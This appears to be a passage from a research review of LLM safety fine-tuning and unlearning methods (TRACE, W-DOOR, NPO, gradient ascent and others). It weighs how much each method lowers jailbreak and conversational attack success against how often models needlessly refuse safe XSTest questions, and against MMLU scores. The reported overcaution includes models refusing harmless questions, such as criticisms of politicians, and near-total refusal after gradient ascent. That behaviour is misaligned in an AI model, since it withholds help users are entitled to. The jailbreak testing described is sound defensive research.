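TRACE tripled the refusal rate at its default setting. At the largest radius, the model refused nearly half of the safe questions, but its MMLU score was only 1.65 points below the original model's.

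The refusal rate doesn't rise in step with the MMLU loss. Raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 accounts for more than half of that loss but adds only five points to the refusal rate. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers MMLU by a third of a point and more than doubles the refusals, while attack success falls by about two points. That last increase looks like a poor tradeoff, but it would be hard to see from MMLU alone.

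The best evidence for TRACE in this table is the comparison with W-DOOR at a radius of 0.01. The two models' refusal counts differ by one question out of 250, and their MMLU scores are almost the same, but the seven conversational attacks succeed 31.32% of the time against TRACE and 59.28% against W-DOOR. Over-refusal therefore can't explain TRACE's lead over W-DOOR, at least as W-DOOR performed in this rerun. The comparison also makes TRACE's larger default radius harder to justify, since it lowers attack success by a further four points but raises needless refusals by five points and lowers the MMLU score by nearly a point.

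The exact rates are doubtful because only two of the twelve published rates correspond to a whole number of responses. Some of the attack scores have the same problem. Missing questions or a different way of counting could explain this, but no such error would turn 5% into 47%.

Li and colleagues measured over-refusal only on Llama, which is a more serious gap. They trained the two 27-billion-parameter models with a radius of 0.2, the setting at which Llama refused nearly half of the safe questions. The same radius may have a much milder effect on small adapters trained for 400 steps, but the absence of any loss on MMLU doesn't show that these models still answer safe questions.

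XSTest questions are also single sentences, while the safety tests are conversations. One conversation that Li and colleagues print suggests that XSTest may miss needless refusals that arise over several turns. The user asks about common criticisms of political leaders, and the model lists fifteen or more. When the user then asks which of them people most often direct at the current president, the model refuses, on the grounds that it can't help with "illegal or harmful activities, including criticisms of political leaders".

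GPT-4o-mini, the judge, recorded this as a failed attack. That fits the definition, since the model gave no harmful help, but it means that a needless refusal improves the safety score. Li and colleagues present the case as over-refusal. The experiments don't test whether TRACE makes models abandon harmless conversations, because every conversation in them has a harmful goal.

### More refusals after other kinds of training

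Safe Unlearning uses a quite different training method, but it also made Llama refuse many more safe questions while barely changing its MMLU score.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a safety experiment, which they treat as a form of unlearning. They started with a Llama 3 8B Instruct model that they had fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions. It gave safe answers to only 46.44% of harmful requests. They then trained it on 2,000 safety examples and 20,000 Alpaca instructions. With DualOptim+, the share of safe answers rose to 97.43%. MMLU fell from 52.53% to 51.89%, but the average over five ability tests rose by about two points. The share of safe XSTest questions that the model refused rose from 0.40% to 28.13%, or from one question to about seventy.

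Refusal rates with the other optimisers tested were between 28.00% and 30.27%, so the choice of optimiser made little difference. More surprisingly, including ten ordinary examples for every safety example did not prevent the refusals. Presumably few Alpaca instructions look dangerous, so the model could learn to refuse anything dangerous-looking without increasing its loss on the retain set. The training used ordinary cross-entropy with no penalty on harmful answers, which suggests that over-refusal is a risk of teaching refusal in general.

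Penalizing harmful answers can make a model refuse safe requests even when the training data contains no refusals. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, built a benchmark of 18 datasets to test unlearning methods. Four contain harmful requests, which they combined with ten kinds of jailbreak, two contain safe requests that look suspicious, and twelve test ability. They applied seven methods to Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with 1,400 harmful examples as the forget set. They stopped training when a model's replies began to lose their meaning, because gradient ascent otherwise reduces the replies to gibberish.

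Zhao, Hu and colleagues counted only direct refusals as safe replies, not whitespace or irrelevant text. For XSTest, three people sorted the replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The table gives results for Llama 2. The ability column averages all the tests except MT-Bench and the one whose questions served as the retain set. In MT-Bench, the model writes replies over two turns and GPT-4o grades them from 1 to 10.

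| Method | Jailbreak success (%) | Safe XSTest questions refused (%) | Average ability (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.28 | 8.00 | 51.25 | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.25 | 98.67 | 47.92 | 2.65 |
| NPO | 39.32 | 54.80 | 50.19 | 4.07 |
| Task vector | 25.64 | 46.00 | 51.40 | 4.17 |
| Ethos | 22.13 | 57.20 | 44.47 | 4.27 |
| RMU | 52.61 | 8.00 | 51.19 | 5.06 |
| SKU | 52.29 | 8.88 | 51.43 | 5.25 |

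Gradient ascent stopped nearly every jailbreak, but the resulting model refused almost everything. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters. The model's average ability rose slightly, but the share of safe questions it refused rose from 8% to 46%. The methods that did not reduce willingness to answer, RMU and SKU, barely improved safety.

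MT-Bench scores fell under every method that made Llama safer. Zhao, Hu and colleagues suggest that scores on the other tests barely changed because most of those tests use simple multiple-choice questions, and that unlearning damages expression more than knowledge. Their examples of poor MT-Bench replies support this, since the retrained models criticised the wording of harmless requests or refused them.

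They also investigated why a penalty produces refusals. In the original model, the internal representations of requests it refuses form a region separate from those of requests it answers. After gradient ascent, the representations of harmful requests moved towards the refusal region, and so did those of the safe questions in XSTest. This would be expected if the most likely alternative to a harmful answer is already a refusal. It also fits their finding that large safety gains appeared only in Llama 2, the only one of the three models that had already gone through preference training.

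Their title describes the seven methods fairly, but those methods and the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. TRACE's default setting reduced average attack success on Llama-3.1-8B by about 33 points and raised the refusal rate by 12 points. NPO, in the table above, reduced jailbreak success by 14 points and raised the refusal rate by 47. The attacks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but TRACE seems to have the better trade-off between safety and refusals.

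### Behaviour can change while MMLU stays still

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used refusals, instead of unsafe responses, as the forget set. They applied NPO to make models stop refusing in one area, then checked whether the models still refused in others. Someone building a tool for security researchers, for instance, might want a model that discusses cyberattacks but still declines to produce bigoted text.

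Removing refusals to general safety prompts, such as those in StrongREJECT, had the widest effects of the experiments. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B in per cent. For the last column, training also included a retain set of ordinary Alpaca instructions and refusals from the other areas.

| Measure | Before | Safety refusals removed | With a retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals: general safety | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
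| Refusals: cybersecurity | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Refusals: bias | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Refusals: toxicity | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| MMLU | 71.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 |

Cybersecurity refusals fell by 80 points, although the training did not target them, while MMLU fell by 0.2. The retain set restored some of the refusals, but MMLU dropped slightly further. A developer choosing between the two models by MMLU score would therefore pick the one whose behaviour had changed more.

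MMLU was stable partly because Mushtaq and colleagues kept only checkpoints that had lost less than 3% on five of its subjects. This rule doesn't seem to guarantee stability, since Qwen models fine-tuned on compliant answers, apparently under the same rule, lost 6.2 points on MMLU. A model can also pass the rule while losing most of its refusals in an area that nobody meant to change.

### Damage compared with what?

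All of these figures compare a model with its earlier version. This is reasonable if the model will not change again, but many users fine-tune open models on their own data. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Change Is Damage* that, after such fine-tuning, the usual comparison counts useful learning as damage.

Some defences are designed to stop later fine-tuning from bringing forgotten facts back. Such a defence simulates the fine-tuning, penalises the model for any forgotten facts that return, and uses a retain loss to keep the model's other predictions close to those of a reference model. The designer has to decide whether that reference should be the model before or after the simulated fine-tuning.

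Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of a word in a retained answer from 0.20 to 0.50 in an undefended model and to 0.45 in a defended one. The defended model is then 0.25 above the original value but only 0.05 below the undefended model after the same update. A retain loss based on the original value would push the probability back towards 0.20. Update-Matched Unlearning instead compares the defended model with the updated undefended one. It records the parameter changes from simulated fine-tuning and adds them to both models, so the retain loss penalises only the difference caused by the defence. It also selects the final checkpoint by how well each candidate learns a new task in a short trial.

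On TOFU with Llama 3.2 3B, Li, Tao and colleagues compared the old reference with the matched one, using the same selection rule. General ability before any further fine-tuning was almost identical, at 92.18 with the old reference and 92.01 with the matched one. After both models were fine-tuned to classify news articles, accuracy was 78.91% with the old reference and 85.16% with the matched one, against 82.03% for the model with no defence. The old reference had made the model slower to learn, which the general ability scores did not show. Reducing the weight of the retain loss did not remove this disadvantage.

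This is separate from the question of how much damage any update of the same size would do. Answering that for TRACE would require a control, such as training the same model on harmless text until its parameters had moved equally far. *ASCENT* (2026), on preserving safety during fine-tuning, uses a related control to test whether the full method's gains come only from its access to safety data. It gives a simpler method the same harmful examples, the same number of safety gradients and the same limit on how much each block of weights can change.

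The TRACE experiments have no size-matched control, but the model trained with ordinary cross-entropy on the refusals is a rough substitute. It had the same data, learning rate and number of steps. Its refusals of safe questions rose by 5.7 points, about half the 11.8-point rise under default TRACE, and it lost 0.29 points on MMLU. Attack success did not fall. About half of TRACE's increase in over-refusal may therefore come from any training on these 400 examples, while most of its MMLU loss seems to come from the parts specific to TRACE.

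### Is it a good trade?

For TRACE, a loss of about one point in multiple-choice knowledge is trivial beside a 33-point fall in attack success. Few users would notice 150 extra errors in 14,000 questions, and four of the five models either gained on MMLU or lost less than a fifth of a point. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest, which consists entirely of questions that look suspicious, so a model that refuses 17% of them could still refuse almost no requests for recipes or cover letters.

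Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 conversations are attacks like those in the tests, and another 200 contain safe questions that sound dangerous. On the Llama figures, TRACE's default setting would prevent about three successful attacks and cause about 24 needless refusals. That is an excellent tradeoff if the attackers want help with a pathogen, but a poor one if they want to make a roommate miserable enough to move out, as the user does in another of the printed conversations. An average attack success rate counts both kinds of attack equally.

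A fair evaluation would grade written answers for quality as well as safety. In *HiRoute* (2026), which improves safety by training prompts instead of the model, one change at the end of the range of settings raised average safety by only 0.7 points but cut rated helpfulness from 7.4 to 6.3. The evaluation would also need to test multi-step reasoning and code, where one bad token can spoil everything after it. The GSM8K result under the earlier DualOptim suggests that a model can lose much of its mathematical ability while its MMLU score barely changes.

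Safe requests on sensitive subjects need a separate test, with harder questions than those in XSTest. A nurse asking about overdoses or a student asking how a toxin works needs a correct and complete answer, which a model could fail to give because it refuses or because it has lost the knowledge. *SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark covering six scientific fields, found signs of lost knowledge. After RMU removed hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge, the rate of harmful answers fell slightly, mainly because the model became worse at biology.

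Evaluations should also test each method at several strengths, as TRACE did on Llama. When only one setting of TRACE is compared with one setting of W-DOOR, a difference in results could come from the methods themselves or from how strongly each was applied. The comparison at a refusal rate of about 12% avoids this problem, but it covers only one model and one pair of settings.

Finally, the runs should use different training seeds, unlike Li and colleagues' five runs. Nobody knows whether a second seed would change Llama's MMLU score by a tenth of a point or a whole point. Training Llama with ten seeds would take little more than a day on one GPU.
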